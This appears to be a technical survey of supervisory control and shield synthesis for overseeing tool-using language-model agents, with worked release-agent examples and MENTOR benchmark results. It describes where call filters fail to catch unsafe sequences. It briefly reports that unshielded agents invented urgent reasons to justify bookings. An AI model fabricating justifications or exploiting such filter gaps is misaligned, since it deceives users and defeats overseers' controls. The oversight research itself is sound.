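Proposition 1 illustrates the result with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot undo the payment. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come. No gate can therefore enforce the rule. In Ray's comparison, an edit automaton can enforce it by withholding each payment until its confirmation arrives.

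This comparison needs two qualifications. The confirmation has to be something that can arrive before the payment takes effect. A receipt from the recipient's bank cannot, so withholding the payment would also prevent the receipt. It also matters how confirmations match payments. The proof works if one confirmation settles all earlier payments. If each payment needs its own, consider the run

*pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, ...*

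Every payment is eventually confirmed, but from the first payment onwards at least one is always unconfirmed. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with resources that a program opens and closes, as an example of a policy that is not a renewal property. An edit automaton that has to keep the actions in order could never safely release them.

Supervisory control can enforce a weaker version of the rule. Let K be the set of finite runs in which every payment has been confirmed by the end. A run with an unconfirmed payment is then in K̄ if the confirmation can still come. A nonblocking supervisor keeps the confirmation possible, for instance by preventing the agent from closing the account that will receive it, but cannot make it arrive. If an uncontrollable event could permanently prevent the confirmation, K would not be controllable, and the supervisor would have to disable the payment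 itself.

### Rules that nobody can check in advance

Ray separates enforcing a policy from analysing it before deployment. A developer might want a tool that checks whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a set that never does is probably a mistake. Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no tool can do this for every policy whose automaton has two counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray builds a policy that advances a simulated program by one step with each of the agent's actions and forbids the action at which the program halts. The policy can then block something exactly when the program eventually halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. A gate could still enforce the policy, because it only has to simulate one step per action.

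Theorem 7 describes a class of policies that a tool can analyse in memory polynomial in the policy's size. Counters in these policies only go up, and each policy compares them only with fixed limits. Once a counter has passed its largest limit, its exact value no longer matters, so the tool needs to track only finitely many values. For a limit that applies separately to each recipient, the tool needs to examine only one representative recipient. The class includes spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

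The release agent's approval rule compares the number of rollouts with the number of approvals, so it is outside this class if approvals can accumulate without limit. The rule is in the class if each approval names one patch and permits one rollout of that patch, because the gate then needs only a small separate record for each patch. This version is also safer, because the agent cannot use an approval for one patch to release another.

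### What the overseer can stop and what it must know

In all the frameworks, an overseer cannot undo a violation, but the frameworks differ in what the overseer can prevent and how much they assume about the system.

| Framework | What the overseer can prevent | Model of possible runs | What it can enforce exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadge and Wonham | Controllable events | Required | Controllable specifications |
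| Schneider | Every step, by halting the program | None | Only safety properties, and not all of them |
| Ligatti and colleagues, edit automata | Every action, with the power to delay and insert | Not required | All computable renewal properties that accept the empty run |
| Basin and colleagues | Controllable actions, by halting the system | A set of possible traces, which may include all | Safety properties whose violations become final at a controllable action |
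| Ray | Every proposed tool call | None | Safety properties that the gate's automaton can track |

Ray's model has no category for events the gate cannot stop, which limits the rules a designer can apply Theorem 1 to. If someone listed *rollout completes* among the actions, the theorem would count the freeze rule as enforceable, because the rule is a safety property that a small automaton can track. But no real gate can block the completion. The theorem gives a sound answer if the rule concerns only calls that pass through the gate, as in "no rollout starts during a freeze".

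An overseer can allow more actions if it has a plant model, which is a model of the system it oversees. Ligatti and colleagues consider a policy that a program must close all its files before it exits. A monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce this in general. But if a compiler has inserted commands to close the files at every exit, a monitor whose model includes those commands can safely let the program open files, because every run will end with them closed.

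A plant model can also make an overseer stricter at the right moment. For example, a supervisor might refuse an approved rollout because an incident could follow. However, the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model leaves out incidents that occur during a rollout, the freeze rule passes the test but can still fail in production.

Liu and colleagues study what a designer can do without a complete model of the plant. The designer has a set of observed traces and a list of traces known to be impossible. Many different plants may fit this data, and the supervisor has to work for all of them because any could be the real one. For an agent, the observed traces could come from logs. Even if no incident interrupted a rollout in the logs, one might in the future, so the designer needs a separate reason to think that event impossible before leaving it out of the plant.

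## The least restrictive safe supervisor and how to compute it

Nothing can stop a started rollout from completing, so no supervisor can permit everything the freeze rule allows. Many supervisors can still keep the agent within the rule by permitting less, and a designer wants the one that forbids the least. Ramadge and Wonham showed that when supervisors see every event, permitting everything that any safe supervisor permits is also safe. So if any safe supervisor exists, there is a least restrictive one. For finite models, a simple procedure finds it or shows that no safe supervisor exists.

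### Why a best supervisor exists

Let K₁ and K₂ be two controllable parts of a specification K. Take any trace s that begins a trace in K₁ ∪ K₂, and suppose that an uncontrollable event σ can happen next. Then s begins a trace in at least one of the two sets, say K₁. Since K₁ is controllable, sσ also begins a trace in K₁, and therefore one in the union. No uncontrollable event can lead out of the union, so the union is controllable too. The argument works for any number of sets, even infinitely many, which means that all the controllable parts of K together form one controllable set:

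sup C(K) = ⋃ { K′ ⊆ K : K′ is controllable }.

This union is the largest controllable part of K. If it contains any traces, some supervisor permits exactly their beginnings. That supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning it allows everything any other safe supervisor allows. To see why, suppose a run counts as finished when it is in K, and take any other safe supervisor under which every run can still finish. The finished runs it allows form a controllable part of K, so they are already in the union.

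For the release agent, one safe supervisor might require the tests before the security scan, and another the scan before the tests. Their union allows either order. In the robot example from Liu and colleagues, the largest controllable part keeps two of the three routes to the goal. Whether the supervisor permits a certain move depends on which way the robot set out.

The largest controllable part can also be empty. The empty set is controllable because it contains no traces that an uncontrollable event could extend outside the set. But no supervisor can enforce it, because every system has at least one trace, the run in which nothing has happened yet.

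Having a single best solution makes the search easier because, as Ramadge and Wonham point out, a designer does not have to compare many candidates, none of which is better than all the others. They also warn that this property fails in some extensions of the theory, for instance when messages to the supervisor take time to arrive. It can also fail when some events are hidden because, as *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* notes, observability, unlike controllability, does not carry over to unions.

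### Removing states until nothing changes

K may contain infinitely many traces, so the computation works on states. The designer first combines the plant with the rule, so that each state records everything the rule depends on. For the freeze rule, a state has to record whether a freeze is in force and whether a release went live during one. The rule then becomes a list of forbidden states, and the computation removes states as follows:

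1. Remove the forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and repeat this until there are no more such states.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to an acceptable end.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

A safe nonblocking supervisor exists if and only if the start state has not been removed. In each remaining state, the least restrictive one disables the controllable events that lead to removed states and permits everything else.

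Steps 2 and 3 have to alternate because removing a state in one step can require further removals in the other. When step 3 removes a dead end, a single uncontrollable event may still lead to it from a state that looked fine, so step 2 must remove that state too. This may cut the only path from a third state to an acceptable end, and step 3 must then remove the third state.

Gu and Zhu state this result for agents as their Proposition 1, which they adapt from Ramadge and Wonham. One half of the proof shows that the computation never removes too much. Let Y be the set of states that runs under some safe nonblocking supervisor can reach. Y contains no forbidden state. No uncontrollable event leads out of Y, because the supervisor cannot disable such events. From every state in Y, some path inside Y leads to an acceptable end. If the computation removed any states of Y, one of them would be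 removed first. Step 1 cannot have removed it, because it is not forbidden. Step 2 cannot have removed it, because its uncontrollable events all lead to states in Y, which had not yet been removed. Step 3 cannot have removed it, because its path to an acceptable end was still intact. So all of Y survives, including the start state. Every event that this supervisor permits and the plant can produce leads to a state in Y, so the computed supervisor permits it too.

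The other half shows that the computation removes enough states. If the start state survives, the computed supervisor keeps every run among the surviving states. It permits no controllable event that leads out of them, and after step 2 no uncontrollable event does either. None of these states is forbidden, and each has a path to an acceptable end that the supervisor permits.

The supervisor can therefore decide from the current state alone. Hausmann, Jha and Piterman state in *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis* that, in general, if any nonblocking supervisor exists, a maximally permissive one exists that needs no memory of the past beyond the current state. For a harness, all the computation then happens before deployment. While the agent runs, the harness tracks the current state and looks up each proposal in a table, as Gu and Zhu note, so the supervisor decides without calling a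 language model.

### A rollout worked by hand

A simplified release agent that already has approval can *start* a rollout if no freeze is in force, or *cancel* the release. An *incident* begins a freeze, and a *thaw* ends it. Once a rollout has started, it can *finish* at any moment, which makes the release live. The supervisor can disable only *start* and *cancel*.

| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
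|---|---|---|
| Ready (the start state) | *start* → In flight; *cancel* → Cancelled | *incident* → Ready, frozen |
| Ready, frozen | *cancel* → Cancelled | *thaw* → Ready |
| In flight | none | *incident* → In flight, frozen; *finish* → Live |
| In flight, frozen | none | *thaw* → In flight; *finish* → Live in a freeze |
| Live | acceptable end | |
| Cancelled | acceptable end | |
| Live in a freeze | forbidden | |

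Step 1 removes "Live in a freeze". Step 2 then removes "In flight, frozen", because *finish* leads from there to the forbidden state. It also removes "In flight", because an *incident* leads from there to "In flight, frozen". The removals stop at "Ready", because the only event that leads from there to a removed state is *start*, which the supervisor can disable. Step 3 removes nothing, because the agent can cancel from both ready states.

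The start state remains, so a safe nonblocking supervisor exists. It disables *start*, so the agent can only cancel. If the plant had no *cancel* event, step 3 would remove both ready states, and no safe nonblocking supervisor would exist.

Letting the agent abort a rollout during a freeze would not make *start* safe, because the supervisor could permit the abort but nothing in the model guarantees that it would happen before *finish*.

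Gu and Zhu's separate *publish* call adds two states, "Staged" and "Staged, frozen". *Finish* now leads from "In flight" to "Staged" and from "In flight, frozen" to "Staged, frozen". An *incident* or a *thaw* moves the run between the two new states. *Publish* is controllable and leads from "Staged" to "Live" and from "Staged, frozen" to "Live in a freeze".

Step 1 again removes "Live in a freeze". This time step 2 removes nothing, because the only event that leads to that state is *publish*, which the supervisor can disable. Step 3 removes nothing either, since a staged release caught in a freeze can wait for the thaw and then go live. The supervisor permits *start* and disables *publish* during a freeze.

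If freezes never ended, the procedure would need a second round on the same plant. "Staged, frozen" would have no path to an acceptable end, and "In flight, frozen" could lead only to "Staged, frozen", so step 3 would remove both. An *incident* leads to these states from "Staged" and "In flight", so step 2 would remove those as well, and the supervisor would again have to disable *start*. It could still keep every release from going live in a freeze, so it would refuse the rollout only because the run might get stuck halfway. Letting the agent discard a rollout caught in a freeze would solve this.

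### Five versions of the release agent

Gu and Zhu ran the computation on a full model of the release agent, from the plan to the live release. They compared five versions. The first three use the optimistic labels, under which the supervisor may disable the completion of a rollout, and the last two use the honest labels. The table shows how many states each plant has, how many remain after the removals for safety alone and after all removals, and how many the agent can reach under the resulting supervisor.

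| Version | All states | Left for safety | Left after all removals | Reached | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, optimistic labels | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
| The same, with an abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| The same, with an abort and a thaw | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| The same, with honest labels | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| Two phases, honest labels | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

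In the first version, freezes never end. If a freeze begins during a rollout, the supervisor can keep the run safe by blocking the rollout's completion, but the run can then never finish. A run also cannot finish if the agent holds an unused approval when a freeze begins. Since an incident can follow any approval, the supervisor disables approval to keep runs from getting stuck. Adding an abort lets a stuck rollout end but doesn't resolve the unused approval, so the agent still cannot deploy. Allowing freezes to end solves both problems.

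The fourth version changes only the labels, and the agent can no longer deploy. The safety removals delete the four states that are forbidden or have a rollout in progress. An approval is useless with *start* disabled, so the next step deletes the two states in which the agent holds one. The agent can reach only 20 of the 24 remaining states, because the other four are end states that come after a rollout.

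The supervisor in the fourth version still avoids the dead end by disabling the reviewer's approval, so Gu and Zhu also made the reviewer's decision and the judgment on the checks uncontrollable. Only six states then remain, all of them ends of runs. The start state is not among them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists for the one-phase rollout.

The removals work backwards through the workflow to the start. The supervisor cannot prevent an approval, which leads to a dead end, so requesting a review is unsafe. Requesting a review is the only way forward once the checks have passed, so passing the checks also leads to a dead end. The supervisor cannot prevent the checks from passing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

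This result depends partly on how a run may end. In Gu and Zhu's model, a run without a rollout ends only when the checks fail or the reviewer rejects the patch. If the agent could also withdraw an approved release, as in the example with *cancel*, a safe nonblocking supervisor would exist, but it would never let the agent deploy. The stronger finding, that no safe supervisor permits a one-phase deployment, holds whether or not runs can finish, because it follows from the uncontrollable completion alone.

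The two-phase version works whether or not judgments and reviews are controllable. The computation removes only the two forbidden states, and the supervisor blocks only publishing during a freeze. But if the infrastructure sometimes published a staged release by itself, the fifth version would fail for the same reason as the fourth.

### Refusing everything

A gate that refuses every tool call is safe only if the start state survives the safety removals. Such a gate is usually safe, but if someone switches it on while a one-phase rollout is in progress, an incident and a completion can still break the rule without any further call from the agent.

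Refusing everything, even when it is safe, usually fails the nonblocking condition because the agent never finishes anything, which is why the computation includes step 3. Gu and Zhu recommend counting both stopping without a result and handing the task to a human as acceptable ends. Accepting the first makes nonblocking a weak guarantee, because a supervisor that permits only *cancel* is then safe and nonblocking but useless. In some plants, such as the one-phase example, that is also the best possible supervisor.

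Designers should therefore check separately that the agent can still do its job. Gu and Zhu check whether any reachable state has a live release. Ramadge and Wonham give a more general method. The designer specifies two sets of traces, a larger one that the agent must stay inside and a smaller one that it must remain able to carry out. A suitable supervisor exists exactly when the largest controllable part of the larger set contains the smaller one. For the release agent, the smaller set could be one ordinary run that ends with a live release, together with its beginnings. The one-phase rollout with honest labels fails this test, and the two-phase rollout passes it.

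Maximal permissiveness concerns only which traces are possible, not how many refusals occur. Gu and Zhu show that a stricter supervisor can cause fewer refusals when an agent keeps retrying refused calls.

### Approvals that the agent can spend

The hand-worked example began with a single approval. To handle approvals in general, Gu and Zhu use a Petri net, a model in which the state consists of marks lying in places. An event can happen only if the marks it needs are present, and it may remove marks and add new ones. (The usual word for a mark is "token", which Gu and Zhu avoid because language models also process tokens.)

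Each approval puts one mark in an "approved" place, and each deployment removes one. At every point,

unspent approvals = initial marks + approvals so far − deployments so far.

A place cannot hold a negative number of marks, so if it starts empty, deployments can never outnumber approvals. This follows from the structure of the net, so there is no need to search through its states.

The model builder has to decide whether an event uses up a condition or only checks it. Starting a rollout uses up the approval and the slot in the release schedule, but it only checks that no freeze is in force, because that condition still holds afterward. Many programs store an approval as a flag that the agent can read any number of times, which lets an attacker replay an old approval. A mark is removed when the agent uses it. Marks can also carry data, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the patch the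 reviewer saw, which ties each approval to one patch.

The same device enforces other limits on how often things happen. For a budget of 50 tool calls, the designer adds a place with 50 marks and has every call remove one. In general, suppose a rule has the form

η₁y₁ + η₂y₂ + … ≤ β,

where yᵢ is the number of times event i has happened, ηᵢ is its weight, and β is the limit. The added place starts with β marks. Events with positive weights remove marks and events with negative weights return them, so the number of marks left is always β minus the weighted sum. If the supervisor can disable every event that removes marks, this place is the least restrictive way to enforce that one rule.

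Such a place does not guarantee that tasks can finish, since the agent may use up its budget halfway through. States must also still be removed when an uncontrollable event can invalidate a condition, as an incident does to the condition that no freeze is in force.

No finite automaton can enforce a rule that compares two unlimited counts, such as "no more deployments than approvals". Adding states only raises the count at which it fails. Suppose an automaton with N states could enforce this rule. There are N + 1 possible counts from 0 to N approvals, so at least two of them, say m and a larger number n, must leave it in the same state. It must then treat n further deployments the same way in both cases. If it allows them all, it allows n deployments after only m approvals. If it refuses any of them, it refuses a deployment that the agent had approval for in the case with n approvals.

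In practice, the designer can set a limit. An automaton that counts up to five unused approvals and ignores any more is safe, though slightly stricter than the rule. The place in the Petri net needs no such limit. The state-removal algorithm needs a finite number of states, which the release agent's net has because it allows only one approval in each run. Ramadge and Wonham's theory never required finiteness, and they deliberately allowed supervisors with counters and unlimited queues.

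### Agents written as programs

Researchers applied maximally permissive supervision to software agents well before language models could use tools. In *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012) studied agents written in a version of ConGolog, a logic-based programming language. A ConGolog program can leave choices open, such as which object to pick up or how often to repeat an action, and the agent makes these choices as it runs. A second program describes the behaviour that the supervisor wants to allow. There may be infinitely many objects, and therefore infinitely many actions and states. Unlike the original theory, De Giacomo and colleagues' version also lets the same action be controllable in one situation and uncontrollable in another.

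In De Giacomo and colleagues' main example, an agent repeatedly picks an object, uses it as often as it likes, repairs it if it breaks, and finally discards it. The supervisor must ensure that no object breaks more than once. Breakages are uncontrollable and any use could cause one, so the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent use an object freely until it first breaks, and after the repair permits only discarding it. If the supervisor could prevent breakages, it could let the agent keep using the repaired object. De Giacomo and colleagues also consider dropping the rule's demands on uncontrollable actions, which in this example leaves a supervisor that restricts nothing.

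They prove that a unique maximally permissive supervisor exists in this setting too, though it may allow no runs at all. As in the finite case, the proof uses the union of all controllable sets of runs. With infinitely many states, however, this union defines the supervisor but gives no procedure for computing it in advance. So they also describe a supervisor that decides as the agent runs. It permits a controllable action only if the specification allows every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow as part of a complete run.

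This check alone can lead the agent into a dead end. Suppose the agent can either take a safe action and finish, or take a longer path whose second action might set off a forbidden, uncontrollable event. The first action on the longer path passes the check because no uncontrollable event can directly follow it. The supervisor must then refuse the second action, and the agent is stuck. To avoid this, the supervisor must also search ahead for a complete run, which serves the same purpose as step 3 in the finite algorithm.

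### What the computation costs

The computation is fast for small models. If the plant has m states and the specification has n, Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm takes time proportional to m²n² at worst. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews a version that removes at least one state in every round, so it needs no more rounds than there are states. Gu and Zhu's bound for their net is the number of events times the square of the number of states. For the two-phase release agent, with 32 states and 18 events, that is at most about 18,000 steps, which a computer performs almost instantly.

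Hausmann and colleagues found a faster method by turning the problem into a game between the supervisor and its environment. In some earlier translations, the supervisor chose a set of permitted events at each move, which made the game exponentially large. In theirs, the environment decides whether the supervisor gets to act, so each state of the plant needs only two positions. For n states and e events, the worst-case time falls from the order of n²e to the larger of n² and ne.

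The main difficulty is the number of states, which multiplies when several processes run side by side. Ten independent release agents with 32 states each have 32¹⁰ combined states, about a quadrillion. Data attached to the marks can cause the same growth in a single agent's net.

Some problems with many processes can still be solved efficiently. Ramadge and Wonham consider a supervisor that must limit how many independent processes use a resource at once, without otherwise restricting them. An algorithm can solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of processes and the size of each, because it can analyse the processes separately. But Ramadge and Wonham report that if the processes share even one event, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem.

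A designer with several rules can also compute a supervisor for each one and allow an event only if all of them permit it. The result is safe, but it may block. For example, one supervisor might forbid publishing a release before the agent has updated the changelog, while another forbids updating the changelog before the release is out. A run can finish under either supervisor alone but not under both. If the rules don't conflict like this, the combination is as permissive as a single supervisor computed for all the rules. Checking for conflicts can take a lot of computation. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) notes that the problem is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number of components, but that this is only the worst case and optimization techniques exist.

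Leaving out detail is another way to reduce the number of states. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018), in *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, describe a delivery agent that must never let an express parcel be late. One road leads to a place where bad weather or road works, which nobody can prevent, may cause a delay. The supervisor therefore bars that road, although driving along it breaks no rule. Banihashemi and colleagues first compute a supervisor for a simpler model of only the major routes, then choose the roads within each permitted route. They prove that the result is still maximally permissive for the detailed model if the labels at the two levels match. A model of the release agent that treated a one-phase rollout as a single controllable action would not meet this condition, because the supervisor can stop the rollout from starting but not from completing.

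## Shields and tool-call filters for language-model agents

Computer scientists who study the automatic design of programs treated oversight as a game against the environment and arrived at nearly the same overseer as the control engineers. The word "shield" comes from their work. Several research groups have since built similar tool-call filters for language-model agents, though most of these check only whether the next call breaks a rule.

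### Offering safe choices or correcting unsafe ones

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, designed small circuits, called shields, that correct the output of hardware too complex to verify in full. In one example, a traffic-light controller for a highway and a farm road must never give both roads green at the same time, and must give both red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield has to correct a wrong output within the same time step, so it cannot halt the system, as Schneider's monitors do, or hold outputs back, as those of Ligatti and colleagues do. It should also change as little as possible, because the controller may have other good properties that nobody wrote down.

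*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and distinguished two kinds of shield:

- A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses. It gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from.
- A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen. It passes on a safe action and replaces an unsafe one.

In the game used for shielding, the agent picks an action a in state s, and the environment then picks the next state from T(s, a), the set of states that could follow. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a strategy as a map from the history to a set of permitted actions. A strategy wins if it always permits at least one action and keeps every play safe, whatever the environment picks. As with supervisors, the maximally permissive winning strategy allows every play that any other winning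 strategy allows.

The computation again removes the forbidden states first and then, until nothing changes, every state in which each action could lead to a removed one. The states that remain form the winning region W, and the maximally permissive strategy permits

S(s) = { a : T(s, a) ⊆ W }.

According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), this strategy exists if the starting state is in W, and a program can compute it in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. A preemptive shield gives the agent the set S(s). A post-posed shield runs the agent's action if it is in S(s) and otherwise runs another action from S(s). *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) constructs post-posed shields this way, by taking one action from the preemptive shield's set.

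The water tank example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* shows why the computation has to look several steps ahead. The level must stay below 100 liters. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The computed shield blocks opening the valve above 93 liters, because at 94 liters, three seconds of full inflow could bring the level to 100 before the valve can be closed. Starting from 93, the level would reach only 99.

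A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them works even if the agent has finished training and has no information about the shield. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two drawbacks. The substitute action may suit the task poorly, and a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. An agent can reduce the first problem by ranking several actions, so that the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one.

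Replacing a language-model agent's tool call would mean running a call that the model never wrote, perhaps one that spends the user's money. Tool-call filters therefore usually refuse the original call, return a reason and wait for the model to propose another.

### How games differ from supervisory control

If the agent's calls are the controllable events and the environment's moves are the uncontrollable ones, the winning region is essentially the set of states that remains after the safety removals in Ramadge and Wonham's theory. There are two small differences. A player in a game must always have a move, whereas a supervisor may disable every controllable event and wait. Players also usually take turns, while in a plant several uncontrollable events may occur before the agent's next call. A modeler can handle both differences by adding a "wait" action and letting the environment choose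 when the agent moves.

A post-posed shield also makes actions happen, which in supervisory control requires forcing.

The deeper difference is that a supervisor should be nonblocking, meaning that the task can always still be finished, whereas a shield computed for safety alone may let the agent wait forever. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020) explain in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* why adding the goal to the game is harder than it looks. Suppose the requirement is "if the reviewer answers every request, the release goes out." A strategy could satisfy it by sending a request and then closing the channel for the reply. The reviewer could not answer, so the requirement would hold even though nothing was released.

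Supervisory control excludes this trick by requiring that, at every point in a run, some continuation still fulfills the assumption. Because this condition depends on which continuations exist, a designer cannot state it as a rule that each run must satisfy on its own. Majumdar and Schmuck express it with "obliging games", which reduce to ordinary games on a larger graph. They also note that processes that run forever may have no single least restrictive supervisor.

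### A call that closes off every good ending

Suppose a support agent can give an engineer temporary access to a customer's files, revoke that access, and close the support ticket. The agent must revoke any access before the run ends, and nobody may change permissions on a closed ticket. The agent grants access and then proposes to close the ticket.

Closing the ticket breaks neither rule, so a filter that checks only the next call permits it. After that, the agent can no longer comply with both rules, because revoking the access would break the second and ending the run without revoking it would break the first. The filter can block both actions, but then the engineer keeps the access.

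Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, makes this kind of check by adding the proposed call to the trace and testing whether the longer trace satisfies the specification. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, goes further and blocks an event if every possible continuation would break one of its rules, which it calls contracts. But it evaluates each contract separately. The agent could still keep the first rule by revoking the access, or the second by leaving the permissions alone, so ContrAgent would also let it close the ticket unless the developer had written both rules as one contract. ContrAgent's search for conflicting contracts before deployment would not detect the problem, because an agent that revokes the access first can keep both rules.

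Now suppose the customer can also close the ticket at any moment. Granting access is then already a mistake, because the customer may close the ticket before the agent revokes access. A filter that looks for one good continuation still permits the grant, since the customer might wait. A shield computed from a game refuses it because the customer could close the ticket first. The state-removal procedure also rules out the grant, because an uncontrollable event leads from "access open, ticket open" to "access open, ticket closed", which has no path to an acceptable end. The designer learns this before deployment and can exempt revocations from the second rule.

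### MENTOR: from a manual to a game

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to oversee language models that use tools, starting from a manual written for employees. In the main example, a company requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights under 500 kilometers, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

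Language models first translate the manual into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Slightly simplified, the rules for a trip from x to y include:

- ¬book(x, y) **W** check(x, y)
- **G** (short(x, y) → **G** ¬flight(x, y))
- **F** booked(x, y)

The first formula uses **W** ("weak until") to forbid booking until the agent has checked the distance. If the agent never checks, booking stays forbidden for the whole run. In the second, **G** means "from now on", so a result under 500 kilometers rules out all later flight bookings on that route. In the third, **F** means "at some point", so a successful booking has to happen before the run ends, and the duty stays open until it does. Each route has its own copy of the rules, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal.

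These formulas cannot handle values with an unlimited range, such as names or prices. MENTOR therefore passes a call's arguments to a constraint solver, which checks them and can also search for values that the rules allow.

A program turns the formulas into a finite graph. At some points in the graph the agent picks a call, and at others the environment determines the call's outcome. Each point records what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The call *done* ends the run, which is acceptable only if no duty is open. Wherever the agent has to choose, MENTOR marks unsafe and progressing calls. An unsafe call breaks a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call brings an open duty closer to fulfillment. At the start of the travel task, both booking calls and *done* are unsafe, and the distance check is progressing. The agent may make any call that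 is not unsafe, even if it makes no progress.

The second mark goes beyond what a supervisor provides. A nonblocking supervisor keeps a path to an acceptable end open, but it does not guide the agent toward it.

MENTOR cannot guarantee that the agent fulfills its duties. A booking service may fail every time, so a shield that required a guaranteed booking would have to reject the task at the start. In their overview, Anand and colleagues instead count a call as safe if some complete, compliant run could still follow. MENTOR also stops blocking *done* after a preset number of calls, even if duties remain open. The limit was 25 calls on one set of benchmark tasks.

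At run time, another language model, the labeler, converts the user's request and any free-text tool results into the labels that the rules use, so its errors become the shield's errors. The verdict itself involves no language model. MENTOR can deliver it in two ways:

- The prompt shield works through text. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the relevant passage of the manual and a specific call to make instead. If it allows a call but duties remain open, it adds a reminder to the result.
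- The token shield changes the probabilities with which the model writes its next token, or piece of text. A token that could only lead to unsafe tool names gets probability zero. A token that continues a progressing call gets ηb added to its probability, and MENTOR then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the experiments η was 0.5, and b starts at 1 and grows with each step in which the agent does not make the call.

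The token shield is close to a preemptive shield because it removes options before the model chooses. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, so Anand and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models. MENTOR still checks the finished call, since individually acceptable arguments may be forbidden in combination.

### How much MENTOR helped

The main measure is the probability that all five runs of a task succeed and comply with the manual. The results below are percentages with standard errors for two parts of the AgentOrca benchmark, which contain 51 bank tasks and 39 healthcare tasks.

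| Model | Bank: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield | Healthcare: no shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 ± 0 | 76 ± 6 | 43 ± 7 | 0 ± 0 | 85 ± 6 | 59 ± 8 |
| Qwen3 | 37 ± 7 | 80 ± 6 | 63 ± 7 | 23 ± 7 | 92 ± 4 | 79 ± 7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 ± 5 | 90 ± 4 | 84 ± 5 | 87 ± 5 | 92 ± 4 | 90 ± 5 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 ± 7 | 80 ± 6 | 67 ± 7 | 15 ± 6 | 82 ± 6 | 74 ± 7 |

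The weaker models improved a lot. Qwen3.6, the largest of the four, was already reliable, and its gains are not much bigger than their standard errors.

Gains were also uneven on MANTRA, a benchmark with four domains. With the prompt shield, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34 ± 7 to 61 ± 7 percent on airline tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23 ± 6 to 26 ± 6 percent on retail tasks. In some cases the shield made an agent succeed more consistently but also made it fail more tasks in every run. In a medical domain called Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five runs rose from 49 to 63 percent, while the share it completed at least once fell from 95 to 86 percent.

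Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other filters on MANTRA. AgentSpec enforces rules written in a special-purpose language, Progent checks calls against permissions that a language model may update during the run, and DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call. The table gives Qwen3's single-run success rate in percent, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points.

| Domain | No shield | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
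|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 71 | 66 | 34 | 80 | 70 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48 | 54 | 45 | 47 | 78 | 68 |
| Retail | 31 | 47 | 33 | 31 | 53 | 57 |
| Airline | 46 | 51 | 45 | 37 | 75 | 70 |

In all four domains, this 8-billion-parameter model with the prompt shield did better than GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 without a shield, though it led Haiku by only four points in Operations. MENTOR did not always score highest; for Qwen3.6 in Operations, AgentSpec reached 84 percent and MENTOR's prompt shield 79. Anand and colleagues used their own translation method to write AgentSpec's rules, which could have put AgentSpec at a disadvantage, but they found that AgentSpec's rule generator gave comparable results.

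Neither shield was better everywhere. On MANTRA, Llama 3.1 often ignored the prompt shield's advice. In one task, the agent had to check the inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium, but it ignored the advice and the patient went untreated. When the token shield removed the option of giving food too early, the agent checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese. Across the four domains, the token shield raised Llama's all-five-runs rate from roughly 5–20 percent to 30–60 percent. On AgentOrca, however, the same model did much better with the prompt shield.

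### What the translation of manuals can miss

All these results depend on the translated rules. To produce the rules, one language model writes a specification and another writes test traces, labeling each as compliant or not. An ordinary program reports where the specification and labels differ. The models then revise the rules or dispute the labels, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. Agreement is evidence that the rules match the manual, but not proof, since both models may have overlooked the same requirement.

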